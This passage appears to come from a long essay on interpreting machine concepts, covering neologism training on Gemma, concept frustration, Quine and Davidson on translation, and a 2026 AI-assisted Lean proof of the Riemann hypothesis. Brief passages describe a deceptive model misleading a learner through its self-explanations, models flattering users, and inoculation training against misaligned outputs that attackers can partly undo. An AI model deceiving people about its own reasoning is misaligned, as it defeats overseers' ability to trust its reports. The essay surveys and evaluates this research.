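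The new words clearly worked, and the descriptions did almost as well on average, which is surprising because training never included a description of any concept. The word for wrong answers started as a copy of "single", yet Gemma's output described such responses as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

However, the 83% depends on more than Gemma's explanations. The researchers asked Gemma twelve questions and supplied the opening words of each reply. A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, then condensed the replies into one instruction. Gemini could therefore have used the style of the replies as well as their content. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with the new word for using "like", because Gemma's replies used "like" often. Flattering or very short replies could have revealed other concepts in the same way.

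A high score also doesn't guarantee a faithful description. The examples of wrong answers came from a request for factually wrong or fatally flawed answers, but Gemini's instruction suggested replying with a random word or a random string of characters. It scored 127%, probably because gibberish is further from a correct answer than a plausible mistake is. Plug-in evaluation measures how strongly a description produces an effect, and descriptions with different meanings can produce the same effect.

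The synonyms were much weaker, and some seem to reflect the word an embedding started from more than what it learned in training. The embedding for short answers started as a copy of the one for "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". The embedding for using "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone".

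### The word "lack"

The idea of testing synonyms came from an informal experiment. The researchers had trained a new word for single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms for it. Gemma's output described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed synonyms including "absence", "void" and "lack". According to the blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt at first thought this was a negative result.

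When the researchers then asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to ordinary questions, the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma listed "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt found that "lack" reproduced the clipped tone of answers produced with the trained word better than an explicit request for a single sentence did.

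Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that people see as unrelated but that have the same effect on models. For example, asking for an "unrivaled" answer made Gemma flatter the user more.

These results need a comparison with words chosen at random, because any odd request for "a … answer" might shorten the reply. The other synonyms offer a rough check. Not every word has the effect, since a "record answer" was as long as an ordinary one, at 42.8 sentences. But a "text answer" had 17.7 sentences, almost as few as a "lack answer". The label "machine-only" also depends on the researchers' own sense of English, and some people might guess that a "lack answer" should leave things out.

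### What new words add to ordinary English

A new word may offer little if English already describes the concept well. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained two new words on another model, Mistral 7B. Their word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, compared with 94.8% for a plain English instruction. Their word for answers suited to schoolchildren closed 69.2%, compared with 85.7% for an English instruction.

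When asked about the second word, Mistral sometimes produced words that don't exist, such as "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily". Park and colleagues think these were failed attempts at the new word, which the model got wrong because it had rarely seen the word in answers.

New words are more promising for concepts that are hard to explain or to show by example. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers that are more probable than a reference answer according to a stronger Gemini model. People can define this property but can't easily recognise it. With the new word, 67% of Gemma's answers had the property, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples. When the concept was short answers, examples worked better, succeeding 92% of the time compared with 74% for the new word.

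The position paper describes an early attempt to create a word for a machine's own standard. The researchers had Gemma rate its own answers out of five, then trained the word "good-M" on the highest and lowest rated. Answers to requests for something "extremely good-M" averaged 3.8, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good-M". The "extremely good-M" answers used effusive language, while requests for "extremely not good-M" answers could produce refusals. People can learn from this that Gemma tends to rate refusals low, but they already have words for refusals and effusive language.

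Most of the other concepts in these studies were also familiar, and the researchers chose them in advance. This let them check the model's explanations, but it means the experiments test whether a model can describe a known concept from examples. They have not yet shown that a new word can teach people an unfamiliar concept. According to the blog post, nobody has worked out when self-verbalization succeeds, and it may be less likely to succeed for concepts that depend less on particular words.

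A new word can be useful for control even if nobody learns what it means. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained a new word on examples of an unwanted behaviour, such as reckless advice about extreme sports. They then added a small set of weights to the model and trained only those on data containing that behaviour, with the word in front of each bad example. Before use, they removed the word. When one model was trained with an English label instead of the new word, typing that label brought back misaligned answers 32% of the time. After training with the new word, typing the English label did so 0.1% of the time. The method failed for flattering agreement with users' mistakes and for harassment, and determined attackers could partly undo it in some models.

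### Learning a concept through dialogue

A name alone doesn't explain a concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and three colleagues, 2025) proposes a conversational chess tutor as one example of what it calls agentic interpretability. The model takes the initiative, keeps track of what the learner knows and misunderstands, and adapts its explanations over several turns. The learner in turn gets better at predicting the model.

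The paper draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that people learn best from tasks they can manage only with guidance. For example, a model that could identify which sacrifices a chess player understands could choose puzzles slightly beyond the player's current understanding. A newly coined word would let the player and the model refer to the concept while working on it.

To measure learning, the paper treats a concept as a function f that assigns a value c to an input x and, where relevant, an output y:

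c = f(x, y).

The value might be whether a certain neuron fires, or whether the model would rate an answer as good. As with the chess tutor, the test is whether the learner can predict c for new cases. If researchers can't compute f, they have to use an indirect measure, such as whether a chess player's rating improves.

Accuracy on new cases should be compared with a baseline. If a concept applies to 20 of 100 chess positions, someone who always answers "no" will be right 80% of the time without having learned the concept. The cases also have to distinguish the concept from features that usually accompany it. A learner who has noticed that a model gives flowery answers high ratings could predict many of its ratings, but would be wrong about a plain answer that the model rates highly. Testing learners before and after the conversation, alongside people who only saw examples, would show how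 much the conversation helped.

The paper describes several limits of its proposal. Models often lack accurate information about the causes of their own behavior, so a fluent explanation may be wrong. A deceptive model could also mislead the learner, which makes the approach unsuitable as the main safeguard in high-stakes cases. The paper suggests that researchers could change a model's activations during the conversation and compare its explanations with the effects, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain operations. Experiments are also hard to repeat because each learner takes the conversation in a different direction. Language models could replace human learners in early tests, but they may already have the concept that people find hard.

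### A claim about concepts beyond human reach

Dialogue can succeed only if people are able to learn the concept. Pierucci and colleagues raise the possibility that models use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists, which they call xeno-representations. If M is the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H is the part of M that people can adequately interpret, the xeno-representations are whatever remains:

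X = M \ H.

If a network can have infinitely many internal states, some properties of those states have no finite description. This follows from an argument about cardinality, the size of a set. Any set of states counts as a property, the one that exactly those states share. Descriptions are finite strings of symbols, so the sets they describe can all be put in a list. But Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain every set of states if there are infinitely many states. Given any list of sets, we can form a new set that includes the first state exactly when the first set leaves it out, the second state exactly when the second set leaves it out, and so on. The new set differs from every set on the list, so if the list contains every set that has a description, the new set has none.

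The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that a network uses any of those properties. The same reasoning shows that most sets of whole numbers have no finite description, but not that a pocket calculator uses any of those sets. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most properties are arbitrary and irrelevant to the network. They also accept that real networks have finitely many states, so every property has a finite description in principle, and the only remaining difference is how long the descriptions are.

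A distinction that a network computes can have a much shorter description than an arbitrary one. In a hypothetical network, a layer of 300 neurons that are each either on or off has 2³⁰⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Describing an arbitrary property of those states could take one bit per state. But if the network has a million 16-bit weights, they fit into two megabytes. Together with a short program that runs the network and specifies which unit to read and where to set the cut-off, the weights exactly describe any distinction that a unit makes.

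Two megabytes of weights would not help anyone understand the distinction. Pierucci and colleagues separate designating a representation, by saying where it is and how to detect it, from interpreting it in human terms. Code can designate a representation without interpreting it. This separation is reasonable, but the cardinality argument doesn't address it, because that argument concerns what finite descriptions can pick out. Whether a distinction has a description short enough for people to use depends on the network.

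The lack of a word for a distinction is only weak evidence that people can't understand it. For example, one feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku has no English name, but "active at about 35 to 55 characters into a line" describes it well enough.

### Searching with human labels

Pierucci and colleagues make a better argument, that the methods researchers use will mostly find human concepts, whatever else the network contains. Probes need labelled examples, and steering methods usually start from a contrast that someone has chosen, such as honest and dishonest answers. Methods that need no labels, such as sparse autoencoders, still tend to favour features that people can name. They compare the apparent absence of alien concepts to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have found no sign of extraterrestrial life in such a large universe.

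Several earlier results fit this argument. Automatic labels often missed the features that count characters, and the J-space contains only what single tokens can express. The search for new chess concepts in AlphaZero avoided this problem by starting from the program's preferences and looking for matching human concepts afterwards.

Pierucci and colleagues propose a similar order of work for language models. Researchers would first look for an internal structure that recurs across many inputs. They would then change it and compare the effects with those of random changes of the same size, using separate data to avoid selecting a result that arose by chance. They would try to interpret the structure only after these tests. If it is stable and has specific effects, but every attempt to interpret it fails, it would be a candidate xeno-representation.

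The last condition is the hardest to apply, because a failure to interpret something may be temporary. The rotations in the network for addition modulo 113 would have met this condition for anyone who didn't know the mathematics of waves. Pierucci and colleagues give only hypothetical examples of xeno-representations. One is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, and a late exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. They suggest that "expectation violation" would describe it only imperfectly.

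Distinctions that people lack may become more common in future, because models that train mainly with each other may be under less pressure to keep to human ones. When researchers trained models that started with human language to cooperate on a task, and rewarded only success, the models' messages drifted away from ordinary language but remained useful to the models. In a related experiment, the messages that models exchanged also changed how they represented what they saw.

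### Concept frustration

If the human list of concepts is incomplete, the concepts on it may fit together badly. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) uses such misfits to look for missing concepts. Its example is someone who believes that the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distances from the North and South Poles. On the Earth's surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other, but someone who dives into the ocean gets closer to both. The believer can reconcile the two distances only by adding the concept of depth.

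The test compares the directions of two known concepts with a third direction that a sparse autoencoder has found. If both known concepts are opposed to the third, we might expect them to agree with each other, on the principle that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. If they both agree with the third, we would also expect them to agree. The three are "frustrated" when the signs don't fit:

sign(s₁₂) ≠ sign(s₁₃ × s₂₃),

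where s₁₂ is the similarity between the two known concepts, and s₁₃ and s₂₃ are their similarities to the third direction. Three arrows in a plane, each 120° from the others, are a simple example. Every pair has a similarity of −0.5. The product of two of these is +0.25, but the remaining similarity is negative, so the triple is frustrated. The size of the product, 0.25, measures how strongly.

Ordinary similarity between directions gives equal weight to parts of the activation that have nothing to do with the task. Parisini and colleagues therefore train a classifier on the task and find the direction g in which a small change to each activation would affect the classifier's output most. They then replace the usual product of two directions q and d with

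qᵀFd, where F = average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ.

Here p is the classifier's estimated probability that the answer is "yes". The average includes only activations where the classifier is unsure, because those best show what could change its answer.

In 50 simulations of each kind of world, this measure was higher for a round Earth than for a flat one, while ordinary similarity didn't reliably distinguish them. In other simulations, frustration reduced the accuracy of models that had to base their answers on the known concepts, but didn't make the task harder for models without this restriction.

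The researchers also tried two real tasks. In one, a model had to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the missing concept was the strength of the sentiment. In the other, a model had to tell gulls from terns in photographs, and the missing concept was a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, frustration between the two known concepts was higher when the researchers left out the third concept than when they included it.

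This supports the method only weakly. Both differences had a p-value of 0.0488, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and came from ten training runs whose data overlapped. More importantly, the missing concept was always one that people knew and the researchers had held back, so they could see that frustration fell once they added it. Someone looking for an unknown concept couldn't make that comparison.

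Frustration can also occur when nothing is missing. The hours a person spends each day on work, sleep and leisure often trade off against one another, so all three pairs can be negatively related, like the three arrows. The measure also picks the item with the highest frustration score in the autoencoder's dictionary, and in a large dictionary some item is more likely to score highly by chance. A high score is therefore a reason to look at an item more closely, but people would still have to work out what the item means. The test would probably not detect a missing concept that is unrelated to the known ones.

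### Quine on rival translations

Philosophers have long debated whether translation between very different speakers has a right answer. In *Word and Object*, W. V. Quine (1960) imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist can't determine by pointing whether the word has its obvious translation, "rabbit", or means "attached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life", because pointing at one of these means pointing at the others.

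The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as that, but would first need to know which expression means "is the same as". If that expression means "belongs with", the speaker's answers still fit translating "gavagai" as "attached rabbit part". Quine concluded that incompatible translation manuals could all fit everything the speakers are disposed to say. He called this the indeterminacy of translation, and held that no further fact makes one manual right. He later stressed that the rabbit example concerns what single terms refer to, while his main thesis concerns whole sentences.

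Plug-in evaluation gives researchers the same kind of evidence the linguist has. If "terse" and "in one sentence" changed Gemma's answers in exactly the same way, the test couldn't show which one the trained word meant.

Researchers can also look inside a network. They could use interventions to distinguish two networks that matched pairs of objects with different formulas, even though the formulas gave the same answer for every input. This access rules out many translations that fit only the outputs. But Quine thought that even a complete physical description of the speakers would leave the choice of translation manual open. A feature that is active for rabbits is also active for attached rabbit parts, so intervening on it doesn't show which of the two it represents. The way the network counts might show this, but only if we have already decided what it is counting.

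If Quine is right, a feature may have no single correct meaning when several translations agree on every prediction and intervention. People could then use whichever is most convenient. This doesn't support the claim that some machine concepts can't be translated, because the problem arises only when a feature has more than one good translation.

### Davidson on untranslatable schemes

Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued against the idea that other minds might organise the world through concepts we could never translate. Davidson first considered a language that we can't translate at all. To say that it expresses a different view of the world, we have to suppose that many of its sentences are true. But our best account of truth for a language pairs each of its sentences with a translation in our own, as in "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if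 snow is white". Davidson saw no way to make sense of truth in a language without translation, so he also saw no way to make sense of a scheme that is true but untranslatable.

Davidson then turned to partial failures of translation. Suppose a ketch, a two-masted boat, sails by and a friend calls it a yawl, a similar boat with its rear mast placed differently. The friend may have misjudged the position of the mast or may use the word differently from us. We can consider these explanations only because we agree with the friend about nearly everything else, including that there is a boat. We can't interpret anyone without agreeing with them about a great deal, and even then no sharp line separates a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. Davidson concluded that we can't make good sense of the claim that people have different conceptual schemes, or of the claim that everyone shares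 one.

Davidson was writing about speakers with beliefs, not features in a network, but his argument raises a useful question for Pierucci and colleagues: how could anyone know that an uninterpretable structure represents something and isn't just a step in a calculation? The natural evidence is a list of the inputs that activate it and the outputs it changes, and making that list already begins to translate it. Their own example, a feature for deceptive promises and deceptive cadences, has an approximate meaning.

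The argument is therefore strongest against the idea that all of a model's concepts are alien to people. It still allows for particular distinctions that people have yet to learn, as long as people can relate these to things they already understand. Language models learn from human writing, so they share much of this background.

Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that some concepts might still be permanently beyond human understanding. He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. Ordinary adults could translate everything these people say, but these people could never understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. If one of them used Davidson's argument to conclude that no concepts lie beyond their own, they would be wrong. On this view, a model might be able to translate all human concepts while having some that people can't understand.

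Researchers could test whether people are unable to learn a concept or have only had it explained badly. They could give people the best available description, examples and conversation, then ask them to apply the concept to new cases. If people repeatedly failed but another model learned the concept from the same material, that would be much stronger evidence of a human limit than the fact that people have no word for it.

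## The Riemann hypothesis proof that people cannot yet follow

In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Computers confirmed every step within a day. Mathematicians still can't explain why the proof works, although it is written in a language that people designed.

### Seventeen million lines and a four-page note

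In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, have real part 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note and source code on 20 November, but no paper. The code is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments that a computer can check. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it.

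*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the note. Its timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, less than six weeks. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas in a simplified setting, and guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. From there, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The result also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function that mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

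According to the note, the paper was missing because a prose version came to more than 250,000 pages of unreadable "slop". *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that three days later Alpöge called that figure a joke and put the real length at about 60,000 pages. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) still repeated the false figure on 4 December. Alpöge also admitted making the text long on purpose and guessed that most of it was unnecessary, so its length is poor evidence of how difficult or unfamiliar the ideas are.

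### How a proof nobody had read was confirmed in a day

Nobody had to read the 17 million lines to check them, but people did have to make sure that they proved the right thing. A long program could, for instance, quietly change a definition and then prove something easier. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. The statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, where experts had examined it. It fits in one sentence: if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.
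2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a lookalike. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools compared it with Alpöge's theorem.
4. Each step follows by the rules of logic. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

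Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a repeat check of all 175,187 files on university servers. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results behind them. Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof could be wrong only if all of these programs had unnoticed faults.

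In this kind of collaboration, human judgement matters most in checking that the statement means what people think it means and in deciding which proof checkers to trust. People don't have to read the proof itself. Checking the statement is manageable here because it is short and uses familiar concepts, but it would be much harder for a theorem whose statement relied on definitions that a machine had invented.

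### Propositions without the idea

Leonardo de Moura released Lean as open-source software in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), and people have developed it since. Every line of Alpöge's code follows rules that Lean's developers wrote. The proof is entirely propositional by the definition used here, since each step is a true or false statement with references to the earlier steps it depends on.

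A much smaller case shows what can still be missing. Suppose a program proves that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 by listing 99 additions, starting with 1 + 2 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6 and 6 + 4 = 10. A child could check each line. But the list doesn't show that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and the other pairs all make 101, so that the total is 50 × 101. Someone who has seen the pairs can immediately add up the numbers to 1,000, as 500 × 1,001 = 500,500, while someone with only the list must start again with 999 additions.

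Mathematicians have every proposition in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis but lack the concepts that would organise them. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of Lean, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Chalmers raised the opposite problem when he argued that a list of a system's active concepts leaves out the propositions they form. Success at translating a machine's work into propositions therefore doesn't guarantee success at translating it into concepts, or vice versa.

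The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero had to infer its ideas from a few examples. Mathematicians have the complete proof, but they still have to do most of the work of finding the idea behind it. This suggests that access to a machine's reasoning is not always the main obstacle to understanding it.

Formal proofs can be understandable. In 2021, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean users to validate and clarify a complicated new proof. People who formalise an argument by hand have to understand each part well enough to write it down. When a model writes the code, people can validate the proof without gaining that understanding.

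### What Alpöge's note reveals

The note names some of the proof's main ingredients. One is Sergei Stepanov's argument for a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers, which mathematicians have known for decades. Its central trick is to show that an equation has few solutions by building a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times at each solution, there can be at most ten solutions.

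A repeated zero of a polynomial is also a zero of its derivative. For example, (x − 3)² and its derivative, 2(x − 3), are both zero at x = 3. Whole numbers have no derivative in this sense, so nobody could apply Stepanov's argument directly to the original problem.

According to the note, the new proof replaces repeated zeros with a long chain of "theta lifts", one for each repetition. A theta lift is a standard way of carrying a highly symmetric function over to another setting. Claude proposed making the chain √X lifts long, where X is the number up to which the primes are counted.

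That number has a natural place in the problem. Number theorists often count primes with the von Mangoldt sum, which adds log p for every power of a prime p up to X. For X = 10, the powers are 2, 4, 8, 3, 9, 5 and 7, so the sum is

3 log 2 + 2 log 3 + log 5 + log 7 ≈ 7.83.

The sum stays close to X, and the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the gap between them never grows much faster than √X. For X = 10, the gap is 2.17 and √X is 3.16. Alpöge predicted that the choice of √X would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but also asked what else it could have been.

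Alpöge's summary can give a specialist a sense of direction, but it doesn't explain why thousands of intermediate results fit together. The Lean checks also don't cover the summary.

### Whether the proof contains foreign concepts

If mathematicians can't follow a proof, it may rest on concepts they don't have, or it may use familiar ones in an arrangement too large and untidy to take in. Several pieces of evidence favour the second explanation, but none is decisive.

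In a March interview quoted by Williams, before the proof appeared, the UCLA mathematician Terence Tao said problems like this one matter because they seemed to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected areas. Tony Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof apparently did not require a new type of mathematics, judging by what mathematicians have understood of it so far. That would rule out Tao's first possibility and leave the second open.

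Zador, a neuroscientist, tried to measure the connections. With Claude's help, he divided mathematics into 35 fields by grouping about 30,000 highly cited papers. He then sorted the files of five Lean proofs into these fields, using the names of the files and of the results inside them. Two of the proofs came from work with AI, one on the Riemann hypothesis and one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The other three were human proofs, including one of Fermat's Last Theorem.

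The Riemann proof scored highest on both of Zador's measures. It scored 12 fields on the first, which is higher when a proof's steps are spread more evenly over more fields. On the second, 29% of the cases where one step used another linked different fields. This fits mathematicians' comments that AI proofs generally range more widely than human ones.

Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that the analysis was automatic. Two of the five proofs were also sorted more roughly than the rest. Unnecessary material can inflate the spread, because the map also counts fields that a proof uses but doesn't need. It would help to compare the original proof with a shortened version.

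More importantly, the map can't detect a new field. It sorts every step into one of 35 categories built from papers that people have written, so it would put an unfamiliar idea in whichever category the idea's name most resembled. A search for features that uses only human labels has the same limitation. Zador's analysis can show how many fields a proof draws on, and that breadth alone could make a proof hard to follow, since few people know twelve fields well.

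Stepanov's argument and theta lifts already existed, but Alpöge's note also mentions simple new ideas from Fourier analysis, which breaks functions down into waves. According to the note, these ideas led to the chain of theta lifts. A new concept can also be a new combination of old ones, like AlphaZero's pairing of a provoked pawn move with a queen sacrifice. A chain of √X theta lifts that imitates repeated zeros may be such a combination. If so, the concept was new to people in November, but it can be translated, since it already has an English description.

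The code also does not show how Claude represented the argument, because it is the model's output and not a record of its activations. Claude may have had a compact representation of the main idea, which the code spreads over thousands of files, or it may have found a long series of steps without one. Zador leans towards the second possibility and compares the method to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching deeper than any person could. The comparison fits poorly with Alpöge's account, in which Claude proposed a specific and surprising length for the chain. Researchers would have to examine the model itself to find out which happened.

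### Shorter versions and readable guides

On 25 November, five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof. Rubinstein describes two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a "readable" one of about 300,000. The compact edition is less than half a percent of the original's length, and six checkers accepted it as a proof of exactly the same theorems, so Alpöge had been right that most of the original was unnecessary.

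Shortening a proof and explaining it are different tasks, and the readable edition is four times as long as the compact one. The shortest code that a computer accepts can leave out the definitions and signposts that a person needs, although Zador argues that understanding comes from compression, from a theory "small enough to run in your head". Similarly, the list of 99 additions could be shortened to a single instruction to add the numbers in a loop, but the loop still wouldn't show the pairs.

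Rubinstein has written a guide to the proof for the zeta function with help from Claude and two other AI systems. Its second version, dated two days after the announcement, is 265 pages long. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves from published theorems, and a main inequality, which is an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces this inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, stated in classical terms, but proves none of them outright. A reader can therefore see the outer structure of the argument in ordinary mathematical language, but the hardest part is still in the Lean code.

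McBurnett lists several other efforts. Jimmie Adriazola and Claude wrote a 73-page account in which they specify the steps they take on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map that links each part of the argument to the code. Within ten days, the company Axiom extended the method to further families of functions, assuming that three published theorems are correct. So people working with AI, at least, can reuse the ideas before anybody has explained them well.

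Lean verifies the proof's code, but nothing guarantees that these guides describe the code correctly in English. The same is true of what a model says to someone learning the proof. Links to the code and lists of unproved steps help because they show readers where to check. Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, calls AI's record at mathematical exposition "decidedly mixed" because it tends to dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the interesting ones.

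Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the mathematician Jack Thorne talk about the proof. They already knew that the theorem was true.

### Must a proof give understanding?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Duede put "proof" in quotation marks in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* because they think a proof must give people understanding. They point out that for most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that made it true. Other mathematicians could then learn those ideas and use them to prove more. A proof also let people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since they could in principle go through the proof themselves.

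The Riemann proof does better on the last point than it may seem. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the checks, and Rubinstein has published the scripts. Readers then have to trust several programs instead of an expert, which is arguably an improvement. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians rely on one another outside their own specialities.

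Alpöge's proof establishes the theorem, though nobody has read it through, while a rival manuscript that people could read does not. Williams reports that hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo. Masullo wrote it without AI, in ordinary mathematical prose, and had not finished it. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

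De Toffoli and Duede could reply that neither text gives mathematicians what they want. That is fair, but it better supports a claim about the purpose of proofs than a claim about what counts as a proof. If a proof had to be understood by definition, the same code could become part of a proof once somebody explained it.

For some purposes, a checked result is enough, even if nobody understands the proof. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, holds that people now know the hypothesis is true, even without the "hows" or "whys". Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that the proof confirms hundreds of earlier results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". For example, in 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that is always right if the generalised hypothesis holds.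 Anyone can now rely on the test always being right without knowing any of the proof's ideas.

People need to understand the proof, not just know that it has been checked, if they want to solve the next problem by similar means or learn whether the method has limits. The Lean and Mathlib communities have full confidence in the proof, but they still look forward to others explaining its new ideas.

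Tao proposes changing what mathematicians reward. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao argues for less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on "proof digestion". This includes explaining, refereeing and publishing a proof, and finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof", which Tao considers the most valuable part. Journals and prizes developed when proofs were scarce, and Tao expects proofs to become abundant.

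Sanderson (2026) argues in *If math is more than proof*, a guest post on Tao's blog, that proofs have stood in for the real goal, human understanding, but do so poorly once machines can produce proofs without that understanding. Sanderson therefore proposes giving academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", much as mathematicians now get credit for proving an open problem. One practical difficulty is that people still have to judge explanations, whereas a computer can check a proof.

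In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from before AI and that the institute hasn't decided what to do, Forshaw reports.

### Two results that people did absorb

Two other AI results from the same month show that people can understand a proof produced by a machine. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network using links with the smallest total weight. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had sought such an algorithm for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Scott Aaronson quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically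 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

The startup Physical Superintelligence found the other result, a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, with a system running a non-public Anthropic model. The proof implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), Aaronson reports that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it, so a proof can be both formally checked and understood by people.

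The three cases differ in subject and difficulty, so we can't use them to isolate what makes a machine's proof intelligible. But Khanna and colleagues simplified the algorithm before they published it, whereas Alpöge released the Riemann proof first and left most of the simplifying and explaining for later. By early December, mathematicians had had the Riemann proof for only two weeks, so their failure to follow it so far is weak evidence about whether they will be able to.
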